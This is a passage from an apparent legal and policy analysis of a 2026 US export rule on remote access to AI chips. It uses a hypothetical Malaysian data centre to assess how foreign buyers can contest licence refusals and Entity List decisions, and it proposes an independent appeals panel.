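Data centres that were already providing this much access when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". In May, BIS had said that genuine operators could continue until further notice. The rule gave that notice six months later, but it was unclear. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says that BIS left important questions about which arrangements qualify for the 90 days. The law firm WilmerHale adds in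 *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the rule does not identify the prohibition that such a licence would lift.

BIS also said that the older licence requirement had always covered chips exported on behalf of a Chinese company, including cases where the company used more than half of a data centre's computing power remotely. It told anyone who had broken this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about past arrangements "contestable". A data centre that rented most of its chips to a Chinese customer in 2025, believing this was legal, could therefore learn in November 2026 that BIS considered the original shipment a violation.

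BIS's legal authority to do all this is doubtful. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it regulate exports of goods, software and technology. Someone who rents out computing time sends the customer none of these, and WilmerHale quotes earlier BIS advice that providing "computational capacity" was not subject to the export regulations. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have extended its authority to cloud computing, but Congress has not passed it.

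BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". This is easier to defend for new shipments, where a licence can depend on how the recipient will use the goods, than when a data centre changes its customers and no chip moves. A court might accept BIS's view that such a change is a kind of transfer, but the statute largely bars judicial review of BIS's decisions, so the question may stay open for a long time.

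The drafting was also unusual. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. (The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) WilmerHale takes this as a sign that parts of the government disagreed about whether to issue the rule. A foreign company that had spent the year building a good relationship with BIS might therefore have been dealing with officials who did not control the rule.

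### Two data centres in Malaysia

A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The limit of 12 million TPP equals the combined TPP of about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's similar estimate of about 750.

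The 2,000 H100-class chips for the hypothetical Malaysian data centre described earlier have a combined TPP of 31.6 million. The limit is 38% of that, or about 760 chips. It will cover fewer chips as they improve. If they were twice as fast as the H100, it would cover about 380. WilmerHale points out that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice the limit as a low-volume order without a licence.

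The company planned to rent its chips to hospitals and universities. If none of them is Chinese or works for a Chinese company, the limit does not affect this plan, but the company's supplier still needs a licence because the chips are going to Malaysia.

Suppose the company bought its 2,000 chips in 2025 and rents 700 of them to the local branch of a Chinese online shop. These have a TPP of 11.06 million, so the company does not need a licence. Renting the shop 100 more would raise the total to 12.64 million, and the company would need a licence from BIS, although it owns the chips and both parties are in Malaysia. WilmerHale's description suggests that BIS adds up the access of all Chinese customers, in which case two unrelated customers with 400 chips each would also trigger the requirement.

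The company might avoid this by using an exclusion for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and other content. If the shop uses the chips only to decide which shoes to show each visitor, the exclusion applies once BIS receives a report about the arrangement. The exclusion does not cover systems that generate new content, so it would not apply if the shop also used the chips to write shoe descriptions.

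The American company that owns the data centre next door can order 2,000 chips, or 20,000, without the licence its Malaysian neighbour needs, provided that the supplier files the monthly reports. If it bought the Malaysian data centre, it could order the 2,000 chips within days for the same building, serving the same hospitals.

The exemption may have a sensible purpose, since American officials can investigate and punish a company in the United States more easily than one in Malaysia if chips disappear. WilmerHale find no exception to the worldwide rule about Chinese customers for data centres that American companies run, so the American company has to follow that rule too. But the Malaysian company cannot earn the exemption by being careful, because the exemption depends only on where the owner has its headquarters.

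The hospitals might not notice much difference, because they could rent computing time next door. They would then depend on an American cloud company and on a US government that can change the exemption. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer report that President Trump has talked about restricting American companies' data centres abroad, though it is unclear what policy might follow.

### How Malaysia responded

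Malaysia has a lot to lose from the rule. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35% of the RM350.4 billion in investments that it approved in the first nine months of 2026. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reports that investors and lenders are reassessing the risks. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports a worst-case estimate by the Malaysian bank CIMB that the country's economic growth could be 0.19 percentage points lower in 2027. The estimate assumed that data centres would face six months of disruption and builders would postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction.

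Malaysia's government did not publicly challenge Washington's right to make the rule. Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said data centres should comply and the rule would give investors "clear direction", according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. He also said Malaysia would ask what the rule required. After the rule took effect, his ministry had still not sent operators an official notice because it was waiting for Washington's answer. Amir Hamzah Azizan, the second finance minister, said "We will comply", though he expected the two governments to find common ground in talks.

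Malaysia may want to stop smuggling partly for its own reasons, and it has had a law on strategic exports since 2010, though its ministers might sound like supplicants to someone applying Pettit's straight-talk test. Johari publicly disagreed about the evidence, saying that Malaysia had received no proof that data-centre tenants had re-exported chips in violation of American rules. "We cannot simply accuse," he added. The government also disputed an American claim that three blacklisted companies were Malaysian, saying that only two were, but it promised to tell data centres not to serve the blacklisted companies.

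A planned Malaysian law is better evidence of American influence. It would require data centres to disclose the AI chips they import, but only those under American export controls. If BIS added a type of chip to its controls, Malaysian law would require data centres to disclose that type too, without any vote in the Malaysian parliament. A parliament could choose this arrangement for convenience and reverse it later, but while the law lasted, American officials would decide part of what it required.

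### Fixed, guided and open decisions

A decision is fixed if an outsider who knew the facts could work out the answer from the published rule. It is guided if officials must consider stated criteria but can weigh them as they think best. It is open if officials only have to be satisfied that there is a risk or that American interests require it. The table applies these labels to decisions under the November 2026 rule.

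| Power | When it applies | What officials decide |
|---|---|---|
| License chips for data centres with Chinese customers | Fixed: above 12 million TPP | Open: case by case |
| License chips for the five countries | Fixed: by destination | Guided: three criteria |
| Exempt American-owned recipients | Fixed: by headquarters, with monthly reports | Nothing further |
| Exclude recommender systems | Fixed: by use, with a report | Nothing further |
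| Presume that a supplier knew of a prohibited use | Guided: if customer information is insufficient | Guided: whether the supplier resolved the doubt |
| License existing services to Chinese companies | Partly open: if access is "significant" | Open: case by case |
| Send an is-informed notice | Open: if BIS sees an unacceptable risk | Open: which items and recipients |
| Add a country | Open: if the Secretary sees a high risk of diversion | Open |
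| Act against a country that tolerates evasion | Open: if BIS thinks it does | Open: which measures to take |

Some of these labels are debatable. The power to add a country has some limit, because the Secretary has to connect the addition to a risk that chips will reach the wrong people. But BIS gives no figure for an acceptable amount of smuggling, so Malaysia could halve its smuggling and still not know whether it had done enough to come off the list. Similarly, BIS decides what counts as an "unacceptable risk" in an is-informed notice.

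"Significant" access probably means access to more than 12 million TPP, and WilmerHale think BIS intended that threshold. If BIS confirmed it, operators of existing data centres would at least know whether they needed a licence.

For the two main licences, the rule is precise about when a company must apply but vague about whether it will succeed. A Malaysian company can tell from its address and its order that it needs permission, but not whether it will get it, which matters more to a bank considering a loan. On Lovett's test, the officials' power is therefore largely arbitrary, though less so than if they could also demand a licence from anyone they liked, a power that is-informed notices come close to giving them.

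The fixed parts of the rule are not necessarily fairer to foreigners. The exemption for American owners and the exclusion for recommender systems leave officials nothing to decide, but importing parties had no share of control over either provision or over the rule as a whole. BIS invited comments until 19 January 2027 but put the rule into force without waiting for them. American officials also have an open power to replace the rule, so they could change any of the fixed lines in the table.

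### Evasion and speed

BIS gives two main reasons for the rule: companies were using data centres abroad to get around existing controls, and cloud technology was advancing quickly. It fears that countries of concern could use the computing power for weapons, cyber-attacks or disinformation. These are also reasons to let officials use their judgment, since people who know exactly where a limit is can plan around it.

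Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100s in each of 20 unconnected data centres. It has access to 14,000 chips, but no data centre exceeds the limit. The company would struggle to train one large model because the chips could not easily work together. If it connected the data centres, BIS would count them as one. But it could still run many copies of a finished model. BIS could use is-informed notices to stop this without lowering the limit for everyone.

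The worry about evasion has some basis. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company with data centres in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia chips over two years, according to The Tech Portal. American investigators are looking into whether someone used the company to get around export controls, which Megaspeed denies. The Tech Portal also cites a Reuters report, published a few days before the rule came out, that Chinese AI companies were trying to secure capacity abroad before new restrictions arrived. If BIS had announced the rule and then consulted on it for two months, those companies would have had more time to do so.

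This is a good reason to act before consulting people, at least for the part of the rule on Chinese customers. It is a weaker reason for officials to decide so much case by case. BIS put the whole rule into force three days after releasing it, so it can change a published number or add a published criterion quickly when the technology changes. Is-informed notices are easier to justify, because a suspicious shipment might leave tomorrow. An order of 2,000 chips for Malaysian hospitals and universities is less urgent. Officials might reasonably keep some of their methods for detecting smugglers secret, but they could tell the company what security and customer checks they expect without revealing those methods.

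## Checking what a refused buyer can do today

Suppose a supplier asks BIS for permission to send 2,000 chips to the Malaysian data centre, and BIS refuses. The company or its supplier can appeal to the head of BIS, or try to persuade an American court that BIS exceeded its powers. The Malaysian government can complain to an international body. If BIS also puts the company on the Entity List, a different procedure applies.

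### Outside ordinary administrative law

People usually challenge American federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. The act generally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before adopting it. People harmed by a decision can also ask a court to review it, and the court can overturn a decision that is arbitrary or lacks enough evidence.

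In section 4821(a) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, Congress exempted officials' actions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on rulemaking, formal hearings and judicial review. The Bureau of Industry and Security can therefore change the chip rules without consulting anyone first, and a buyer cannot bring the usual kind of lawsuit over a refused licence.

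The section makes two exceptions. One covers civil penalties for breaking export control law, which officials can impose only after offering a formal hearing. The other covers penalties under a law against taking part in certain foreign boycotts. A data centre therefore has a right to a formal hearing if BIS wants to fine it for smuggling chips, but not if it has done nothing wrong and only wants to buy them.

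Congress kept some oversight. The president must notify two congressional committees before amending the export regulations and explain why. The U.S. Code also requires a yearly report to Congress that includes how long licences take. A sympathetic senator could ask awkward questions about the Malaysian refusal, but senators are not accountable to Malaysian voters.

### An appeal to the head of BIS

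When BIS intends to refuse a licence, it must tell the applicant in writing within five days of deciding. Under BIS's *§ 750.6 Denial of license applications*, the notice gives the legal basis for the refusal, any changes to the application that would make BIS reconsider, and the specific reasons, as far as American national security and foreign policy allow. The applicant is normally the supplier, so the Malaysian company may hear about this second-hand.

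Under BIS's *Part 756*, anyone "directly and adversely affected" by an administrative action can appeal, which appears to include a foreign buyer as well as the supplier. The appeal must arrive within 45 days of the date on the notice. If the supplier took three weeks to pass on the notice, the Malaysian company would have 24 days to write its appeal and get it to Washington.

The Under Secretary of Commerce for Industry and Security, who runs BIS, makes the decision or delegates it to a deputy or another BIS official. The company submits a written statement and can ask for an informal hearing, which the Under Secretary may refuse. The Under Secretary can also consult anyone and consider any other information. The procedure doesn't require BIS to show the company that information, so the company may have to guess what it needs to disprove.

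The Under Secretary must decide "within a reasonable time" and give written reasons, and the decision is final. BIS's original decision normally stays in force during the appeal. The Under Secretary can suspend that decision, which might help a company whose licence BIS has just revoked. But suspending a refusal would not give the data centre permission.

This procedure could correct a simple mistake, such as confusing the company with a similarly named smuggler. It is less useful when the company and BIS disagree about how much risk is acceptable, because the Under Secretary is responsible for the policy that led to the refusal. The company would also struggle to argue that BIS had underestimated the Malaysian government's enforcement, because it may not know what the two governments have told each other.

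The appeal does not cover regulations, so the company could ask the Under Secretary to reverse the refusal, but not to remove Malaysia from the countries whose buyers need licences. It could ask BIS to change the regulation at any time, but the appeal procedure's guarantee of a written answer with reasons would not apply.

This exclusion may also affect is-informed notices. A company that receives one from BIS can probably appeal, because the notice looks like an administrative action. But BIS can choose to publish the same restriction as an amendment to the regulations instead, in which case nobody can appeal.

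### Getting off the Entity List

To put a company on the Entity List, officials need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it is involved, or may become involved, in activities against American security or foreign policy interests. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides. BIS then publishes the company's name. Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, notes that these announcements often don't explain in detail why the committee considers a company a threat.

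BIS (2008) widened the grounds for listing a company and made explicit that a listed company has a right to ask for removal. The company writes to the committee's chair with its reasons. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, a majority of the committee can add a company, which means three departments if all five take part. Removal takes a unanimous vote, so any department taking part can block it.

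Suppose each of the five departments has an independent 80% chance of finding the company's evidence convincing. There is then about a 94% chance that at least three would vote for removal, but only about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that all five would. Real departments influence each other, so the gap may be smaller, but a company with a good case could still easily stay on the list because one department had doubts.

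A department that loses the vote can appeal to a more senior committee, then to a review board and finally to the president, but the company can't. If four departments wanted to remove it from the list and one objected, the company would need one of the four to care enough to appeal.

The committee is supposed to vote within 30 days of the chair circulating a request, unless all its members agree to wait. However, BIS reviews the request internally before passing it to the committee, which can add time. The reply must include the decision and a statement that it is final, but need not give reasons. The company cannot appeal the decision to the Under Secretary. Moloney recommends that BIS give listed companies reasons based on facts, hire more staff, and publish a more realistic timetable for removals.

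Removal can be slow even after the committee agrees to it. BIS listed Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, on 22 July 2020 for allegedly using the forced labour of Muslim minorities at its spinning mill in Xinjiang, which the company denied. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2021), the company sued in July 2021, and on 31 July the committee decided to remove it, subject to conditions. Four weeks later, the company told the court that the government had given it no concrete timeline. The two sides were still negotiating, so some of the delay may have concerned the conditions. But the company was still on the list in July 2022, nearly a year after the committee's decision.

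Companies that BIS has not named can have a similar problem. In September 2025 BIS extended Entity List restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed companies. It let those companies request exemptions, but soon suspended both the new restrictions and the right to request exemptions until 9 November 2026. *Out of Control*, Teter's 2026 law journal comment, estimates that this Affiliates Rule covers tens of thousands of companies. If even a tenth of 20,000 such companies requested exemptions, the committee would have to consider 2,000 requests, each needing a unanimous vote.

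### What remains in court

Despite the exemption from the APA, a company can still sue on the claim that officials acted ultra vires, or beyond their legal powers. This kind of lawsuit is older than the APA and doesn't depend on it. But in July 2022 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, decided two cases that leave foreign buyers little hope of winning one.

BIS accused the delivery company FedEx of 53 violations for carrying aircraft parts and equipment to restricted recipients in France and Pakistan. FedEx's screening software allegedly flagged a recipient only if its name exactly matched the one on the Entity List. FedEx paid $500,000 to settle, then sued about a year later. In the D.C. Circuit case *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022), it argued that BIS had no authority to hold it liable for helping others break the rules if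 FedEx did not know what they were doing. The court dismissed the case.

The standard that the judges applied is more important for other companies. To win, a company must show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition in the statute that is "clear and mandatory". Ordinary mistakes of law or fact aren't enough. The D.C. Circuit compared such a claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football.

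The D.C. Circuit rejected Changji Esquel's appeal eleven days later, in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022). The company had asked for an order taking it off the list while its lawsuit continued. It pointed out that the statute requires the Commerce Secretary to list foreign parties for reasons such as weapons, terrorism and threats to critical infrastructure. Human rights appear elsewhere in the statute, among the general aims of export control.

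The judges relied on another provision, which lets the Secretary take "any other action as is necessary" to carry out the statute unless some law prohibits it. They thought this easily covered listing companies for human rights abuses. Even if they had found the statute ambiguous, the company would have lost, because an ambiguous statute does not contain a clear prohibition.

The company also argued that BIS had broken its own regulation by failing to provide specific facts about forced labour. The judges refused to examine the evidence, because that would give the company much of the review that Congress had ruled out. They also doubted that an agency's breach of its own regulations could ever support an ultra vires claim.

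This weakens even the parts of the chip rules that look precise. If BIS miscalculated a data centre's TPP and therefore refused it a licence, the company could show the Under Secretary the correct arithmetic. But if the Under Secretary ignored the correction, a court would probably treat the error as an ordinary mistake, and the rule would then fail Lovett's test.

The D.C. Circuit ruled only on a temporary order, not on the whole lawsuit, and Teter thinks it misread the statute. Teter also argues that a future plaintiff could distinguish its case from Changji Esquel's if BIS had used the Entity List for economic bargaining instead of human rights. The U.S. government suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of a deal in which China agreed to halt export controls on rare earths, which suggests Washington did not consider the rule essential to national security. Even so, Teter calls relief in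 American courts a long shot.

A company might instead claim that BIS violated the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars the government from taking away someone's liberty or property without due process. FedEx argued that holding it liable for other people's violations denied it due process. The district judge rejected that claim because BIS's approach was a rational way to protect national security, and FedEx did not appeal that part of the ruling. Changji Esquel also claimed a denial of due process in its lawsuit, but it didn't use that claim to seek the temporary order, so the appeals court did not rule on it.

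A Malaysian company would first have to show that the Constitution protects it. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020), the Supreme Court said that foreign citizens outside US territory have no constitutional rights. Lower courts have allowed constitutional claims by foreign organisations with substantial connections to the United States, such as property there. A data centre company whose only connection is an undelivered order would have a weak case.

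If a case did depend on evidence, the company might never see it. BIS's *Information Sharing for Purposes of Judicial Review* (2020) lets the government show classified information to the judge without showing it to the other side. BIS adopted this rule without asking for comments, saying it made no substantive change to the regulations. Officials have good reason to protect an informant's name, but if an intelligence report confused the Malaysian company with another firm at the same address, the company would be best able to spot the mistake and would not know the report existed.

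### Does *Loper Bright* help?

For forty years, American judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, a practice known as *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. A company might hope this would make them less willing to let BIS stretch terms such as "national security".

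Moloney sees some danger for BIS but expects courts to keep upholding its Entity List decisions. Congress can still give an agency discretion, and BIS has expertise in judging which companies might divert American goods.

Another reason to expect little change is that the Supreme Court based *Loper Bright* on the APA's instructions to judges, which section 4821(a) excludes from export control cases. The D.C. Circuit had also held that an ultra vires claim faces a harder test than *Chevron*, and these companies must still meet that test now that *Chevron* is gone. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), decided after *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court confirmed that ultra vires claims should rarely succeed.

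Judges can be much more willing to overrule the government when the APA applies. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a different federal appeals court overturned sanctions on parts of Tornado Cash, a service that makes cryptocurrency payments harder to trace. The Treasury had cited national security there too, but the plaintiffs could sue under the APA, and the judges decided for themselves whether the statute covered software that nobody could own or control. The chip buyer's difficulty therefore comes partly from judges' respect for the government on security matters, but much of it comes from an exemption that Congress wrote and could repeal.

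### If the Dutch government refused

Dutch law gives exporters a more ordinary way to challenge the government. Suppose the Netherlands refuses ASML a licence to ship a lithography machine to a foreign chip factory. Under the General Administrative Law Act, anyone whose interests are directly affected by a decision, which would clearly include ASML, normally has six weeks to object to the authority that made it and can then go to court.

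The judges would probably leave ministers considerable freedom to decide what threatens national security. But they could annul the refusal if the government had failed to investigate the facts properly, consider the interests involved or give adequate reasons. The government might then refuse again for better reasons. Even so, ASML would have made officials defend their reasoning to someone outside the government, which an American exporter cannot do.

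The factory that ordered the machine is in a less certain position. Being foreign would not disqualify it, but Dutch courts have often turned away people whose interest in a decision arises only through a contract with the party to whom the decision was addressed. The factory could reply that the government refused the licence because of who would use the machine, so the decision was about the factory itself. This seems a good argument, but a court might not accept it.

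ASML could appeal the refusal itself, but it has other machines to sell and other licences to request, so it might decide that one customer was not worth a dispute with its government. Unless the court let the factory sue for itself, the factory's protection would depend on ASML's commercial judgement.

### Complaints by one government against another

The Malaysian government has few options. Teter explains that the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, could hear a claim that American controls violate Malaysia's sovereignty only if the United States agreed. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s in response to a case brought by Nicaragua. Malaysia can't sue in an American court under international law either, because the US government is immune from such lawsuits unless it consents.

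A panel of trade experts at the World Trade Organization (WTO) can hear a complaint against the United States without American consent to each case, because all WTO members have agreed to its system for settling disputes. Only governments can bring complaints, so the data centre would have to persuade Malaysia to act for it. Congress has also barred private parties from using WTO rules to challenge the US government in American courts.

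China tried this route in December 2022, when it requested consultations with the United States over the chip controls that BIS had introduced two months earlier. Consultations are the compulsory first stage of a dispute, and if they fail, the complaining government can ask for a panel. By early 2025 the dispute had not gone to a panel.

A panel would have to interpret the security exception in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main treaty on trade in goods. The treaty generally forbids governments from restricting exports, but lets them take action they consider necessary to protect their "essential security interests" in certain circumstances, including war or another "emergency in international relations". A separate part of the exception covers trade in arms and in goods meant for a military establishment.

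The United States argues that each government must judge for itself what its security requires, and that panels should not review that judgment. In 2019 a panel rejected this view in a dispute over Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods travelling through Russia. It held that panels can decide whether an emergency exists, that a government must act in good faith, and that its restrictions must have some plausible connection to the security interest it names. Russia still won because its conflict with Ukraine was clearly an emergency and the restrictions were plausibly related to it.

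In December 2022, however, WTO panels ruled against US tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States had justified the tariffs on national security grounds, but the panels found that the problems it cited, such as global excess steel production, did not amount to an emergency in international relations.

Under these rulings, the United States could argue that China might use advanced chips for weapons and that the military rivalry between them is an emergency. China could reply that ordinary businesses use many of the restricted chips. Malaysia might have a stronger complaint because it is not in conflict with the United States, but American officials would point to the chips that smugglers allegedly move through Malaysia. They would find it harder to argue that refusing chips to Malaysian hospitals responds to any emergency.

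However, winning might achieve little. The losing government can appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, and a ruling has no binding effect while an appeal is pending. The United States has blocked new appointments for years, and the last member's term ended in 2020, so an appeal now stays pending indefinitely. The United States appealed the steel rulings in January 2023, which left them without effect. Teter, writing in 2026, expects a WTO complaint about chip controls to be fruitless until the United States lets other WTO members appoint judges again.

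### Which routes count

Under the working test, an importing party must be able to contest a decision in a forum that can change it. The two procedures inside the US government meet this condition as worded, because they can change a refusal or a listing. But the officials who decide belong to the government whose power the buyer wants checked. Pettit's standard requires an outside check, so by that standard the procedures are only requests for reconsideration. American judges are independent of those officials but can correct only the most extreme errors. The Dutch courts come closest to meeting the standard, at least for the exporter.

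The test also requires that importing parties share control over the rules and the forum. They have no share of that control in the American or Dutch procedures. They have some at the WTO, where member governments negotiated the rules together, but the United States has been able to disable the appeal system on its own.

| Route | Who can use it | Who decides, and how fast | What the decision can change | Contestation? |
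|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal inside BIS | Anyone directly and adversely affected, within 45 days | The head of BIS, in a "reasonable time" | A refused licence, but not a regulation | In form only |
| Entity List removal | The listed party | A committee of US departments, within 30 days of receiving the request, but often later | The listing, if the vote is unanimous | In form only |
| Ultra vires lawsuit | A company that BIS has harmed | US judges, with no fixed deadline; Changji Esquel's request for temporary relief took under three months in the first court, and a year including the appeal | A decision that violates a clear prohibition | Only for extreme errors |
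| Due process lawsuit | A company that the US Constitution protects | US judges, with no fixed deadline | A decision that violates constitutional rights | Unlikely for most foreign buyers |
| Dutch administrative court | The exporter; possibly the foreign customer | Dutch judges, after an objection to the government | A refused licence, though the government may refuse again | Yes for the exporter; uncertain for the customer |
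| WTO complaint | Member governments | A panel, usually over a year or more | Nothing binding if the loser appeals | No |
| International Court of Justice | Governments, if the United States consents | The court's judges | Nothing without that consent | No |

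## Designing the right to object and to appeal

Today the Malaysian data centre company can ask BIS to reconsider the refusal, but no American judge will correct an ordinary mistake in it. A right that met the working test would let the company appeal the refusal to someone outside the US government who could reverse it. It would also let the company comment on the rule behind the refusal before officials adopted that rule.

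In *Republicanism*, Pettit explains how such a right can take the place of consent. No government could act if everyone affected had to agree to each decision, so he asks instead that people always be able to contest decisions effectively. For this, officials must decide for reasons that others can dispute, and people must have a way to raise objections and a forum that will give them a proper hearing. In *On the People's Terms*, he adds that if officials keep having to defend their decisions with reasons that all sides accept as relevant, those reasons become standards over time that later officials find hard to ignore.

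Pettit's demand for reasons counts against decisions that governments reach purely by bargaining. When the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule in return for Chinese concessions on rare earths, it helped thousands of companies without assessing any company's conduct. It could restrict them again the same way, and none could object that officials had misjudged it.

### Before the rule and after the decision

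Before a rule takes effect, officials need to publish a draft, explain it and answer the objections they receive. Without notice, a buyer can lose its supply within days, so it has to stay on good terms with officials in case they are planning a new rule. Without reasons, it has to guess what would satisfy them. And if officials have no duty to answer, buyers can only petition them, since officials can read every objection, change nothing and never say why.

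Some rules can't wait for a consultation, because buyers would rush to order chips before the rules took effect. In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, suggested that when officials had to decide quickly whether a product was already available abroad, they could publish their finding and invite comments to guide later findings. An urgent chip rule could likewise take effect at once, but expire after 120 days unless officials had answered the objections.

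Officials could answer every objection and still adopt the rule they wanted. The working test also requires shared control over the rules, which would take a treaty that gave importing parties a vote.

After a refusal, the company needs further protections. For each one, the table lists the power that officials or others would keep without it.

| What the company needs | What happens without it |
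|---|---|
| Standing to appeal in its own name | The supplier decides whether to appeal, so the company depends on the supplier's goodwill as well as the officials' |
| The substance of the evidence | Officials can refuse for any motive, because the company doesn't know what to disprove |
| A reviewer whom the supplier state doesn't control | The company has to please the same government twice |
| A deadline | Officials can wait until the company's loan or contract runs out |
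| A remedy that takes effect by itself | The company can win and still have to ask the officials for its chips |

Standing to appeal must extend beyond the company to individuals such as researchers. A researcher has her own claim to freedom, which her government may not bargain away, so she should be able to appeal a decision that cuts off computing time she was using or had arranged to use. Her government could support the appeal but not block it. Someone who only hoped chips would become cheaper would not have standing.

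### The terrorist sanctions list

The UN has already tried to add rights to object and appeal to a security regime. A committee of all fifteen Security Council members lists people and groups it associates with al-Qaida or, more recently, Islamic State (ISIL). Every UN member must freeze the assets of those listed and stop them from travelling. Like the Entity List, this list is meant to prevent harm, so the committee doesn't need a conviction and often relies on secret intelligence.

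Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, went on the list on 17 October 2001 at the request of the United States. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Yassin Abdullah Kadi, Re* (2013), the EU copied the listing two days later, and Kadi sued in December. A lower EU court dismissed his case in 2005. It reasoned that the EU had to carry out the Security Council's decision, so European judges could test the EU's listing only against the few rules of international law that nobody may override.

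The Court of Justice reversed that ruling in 2008. It held that EU judges must fully review whether EU measures respect fundamental rights, even when the measures carry out a UN decision. Officials had shown Kadi no evidence and given him no chance to respond. The judges accepted that officials need not warn people before first listing them, since a warning could defeat the freeze. But officials had to give their reasons when they listed someone or as soon as possible afterwards. The court left the freeze in place for up to three months so officials could correct their procedure.

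Officials then sent Kadi the UN committee's summary of its reasons, considered his reply and kept him on the list. In July 2013 the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that decision too, after examining the reasons one by one. The committee alleged that his firms in Albania had passed money to extremists, but the judges found this too vague because the summary did not identify the firms, the extremists or the dates. The other allegations were specific enough, but Kadi had denied them in detail and officials had produced no evidence to support them. One was that in 1992 he had hired a man with alleged links to Osama bin Laden. The judges thought this might have justified listing him in 2002 but could not by itself justify keeping him on the list in 2008.

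The UN committee had by then removed Kadi itself, in October 2012. The freeze had lasted eleven years, including four after his first victory.

European judges could help Kadi because the UN relies on governments to freeze people's money. Chip controls give foreign courts fewer chances to intervene. When the US government refuses a licence, no other government has to carry out the refusal, so judges elsewhere have nothing to annul. But if a joint restriction also required the Dutch government to refuse licences, Dutch judges could review those refusals.

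The UN Security Council created the Office of the Ombudsperson in December 2009, fifteen months after the first Kadi judgment. The Charity & Security Network describes the office as a response to complaints that people on the sanctions list lacked due process. The Ombudsperson asks governments for information, interviews the person asking to be removed from the list, and reports to the sanctions committee.

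At first the Ombudsperson's report could only set out the arguments, and the committee removed a name only if all fifteen members agreed. If each member had an independent 5% chance of objecting, only 46% of proposed removals would have succeeded (0.95¹⁵). The Security Council reversed the default in 2011, so when the Ombudsperson recommends removing a name, the sanctions now end 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all fifteen members decide to keep them. A member that disagrees can still send the case to the full Council, where a permanent member could veto the removal. The United Nations said in 2024 that the committee had never overturned a recommendation.

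The UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson submitted pursuant to Security Council* (2024) covers cases up to 26 September of that year. The office had accepted 111 petitions, and 102 cases had completed the process. The committee granted 71 requests and denied 31. It removed 66 people and 28 organisations from the list as a result, and only after someone outside the committee had looked at the evidence. The 70% approval rate doesn't mean that 70% of the list was wrong, since people with strong cases are more likely to apply and some may have changed their behaviour since being listed.

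The office is less independent than these results suggest. The Ombudsperson works on the same contract terms as the UN's sanctions experts, who take direction from the committee, and successive reports to the Council have criticized this. The Council last renewed the mandate in June 2024, for 36 months, and could let it lapse. The Ombudsperson also can't make governments cooperate. In the two cases the office completed between March and September 2024, seven states did not respond. The Court of Justice held in 2013 that the UN procedure, even after improvements, did not give listed people effective judicial protection. It cited the European Court of Human Rights, which had endorsed the same view by Switzerland's highest court.

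Since 2011 the committee has been really constrained, because it can overturn a recommendation only if all fifteen members agree. The full Council has no such constraint. Its members have not interfered with the recommendations so far, but a permanent member that wanted to keep an enemy on the list could do so. In Pettit's terms, a petitioner still depends partly on the good will of the five permanent members.

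A businessman usually needs an appeal to get off the list, but a head of state whom other governments want to deal with may get off faster through politics, without one. According to Security Council Report (2026), an organisation that follows the Council's work, Ahmed al-Sharaa came off the list in November 2025, when he was already president of Syria. Three months later, the committee removed the group he had once led.

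### Who sits on the panel

A three-member chip appeals panel is the obvious compromise between supplier and importing states. Supplier states would provide one member, importing states another, and a registrar would draw the chair by lot from a list that both groups had approved. No American or Malaysian would sit on a Malaysian company's case against BIS. Foreign buyers would have reason to doubt the panel's rulings if the United States appointed every member. If importing states appointed them all, Washington would probably refuse to take part, and the panel might approve sales that endangered people elsewhere.

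Governments can disable such a panel by not filling its seats, as the United States did to the WTO's Appellate Body. Seats can also stay empty because governments can't agree, even if none of them means to block the panel. Security Council Report noted that in August 2026 Council members still had not agreed who would chair their committees that year. An outsider should therefore fill any seat that stays empty for 60 days. The Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague already chooses arbitrators in some disputes when the parties can't agree. Panel members would also need single fixed terms and salaries that neither group could cut.

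The panel's powers need limits too. If it could only correct arithmetic, officials could still use a vague rule to justify refusals, but if it could approve any sale it liked, the panel itself would dominate importing parties and the public. It could instead review whether the published rule allows the reason for a refusal, whether the evidence supports that reason, and whether a milder condition, such as regular inspections, would be enough. Publishing its rulings would let later buyers rely on them, which is the slower effect that Pettit hopes for.

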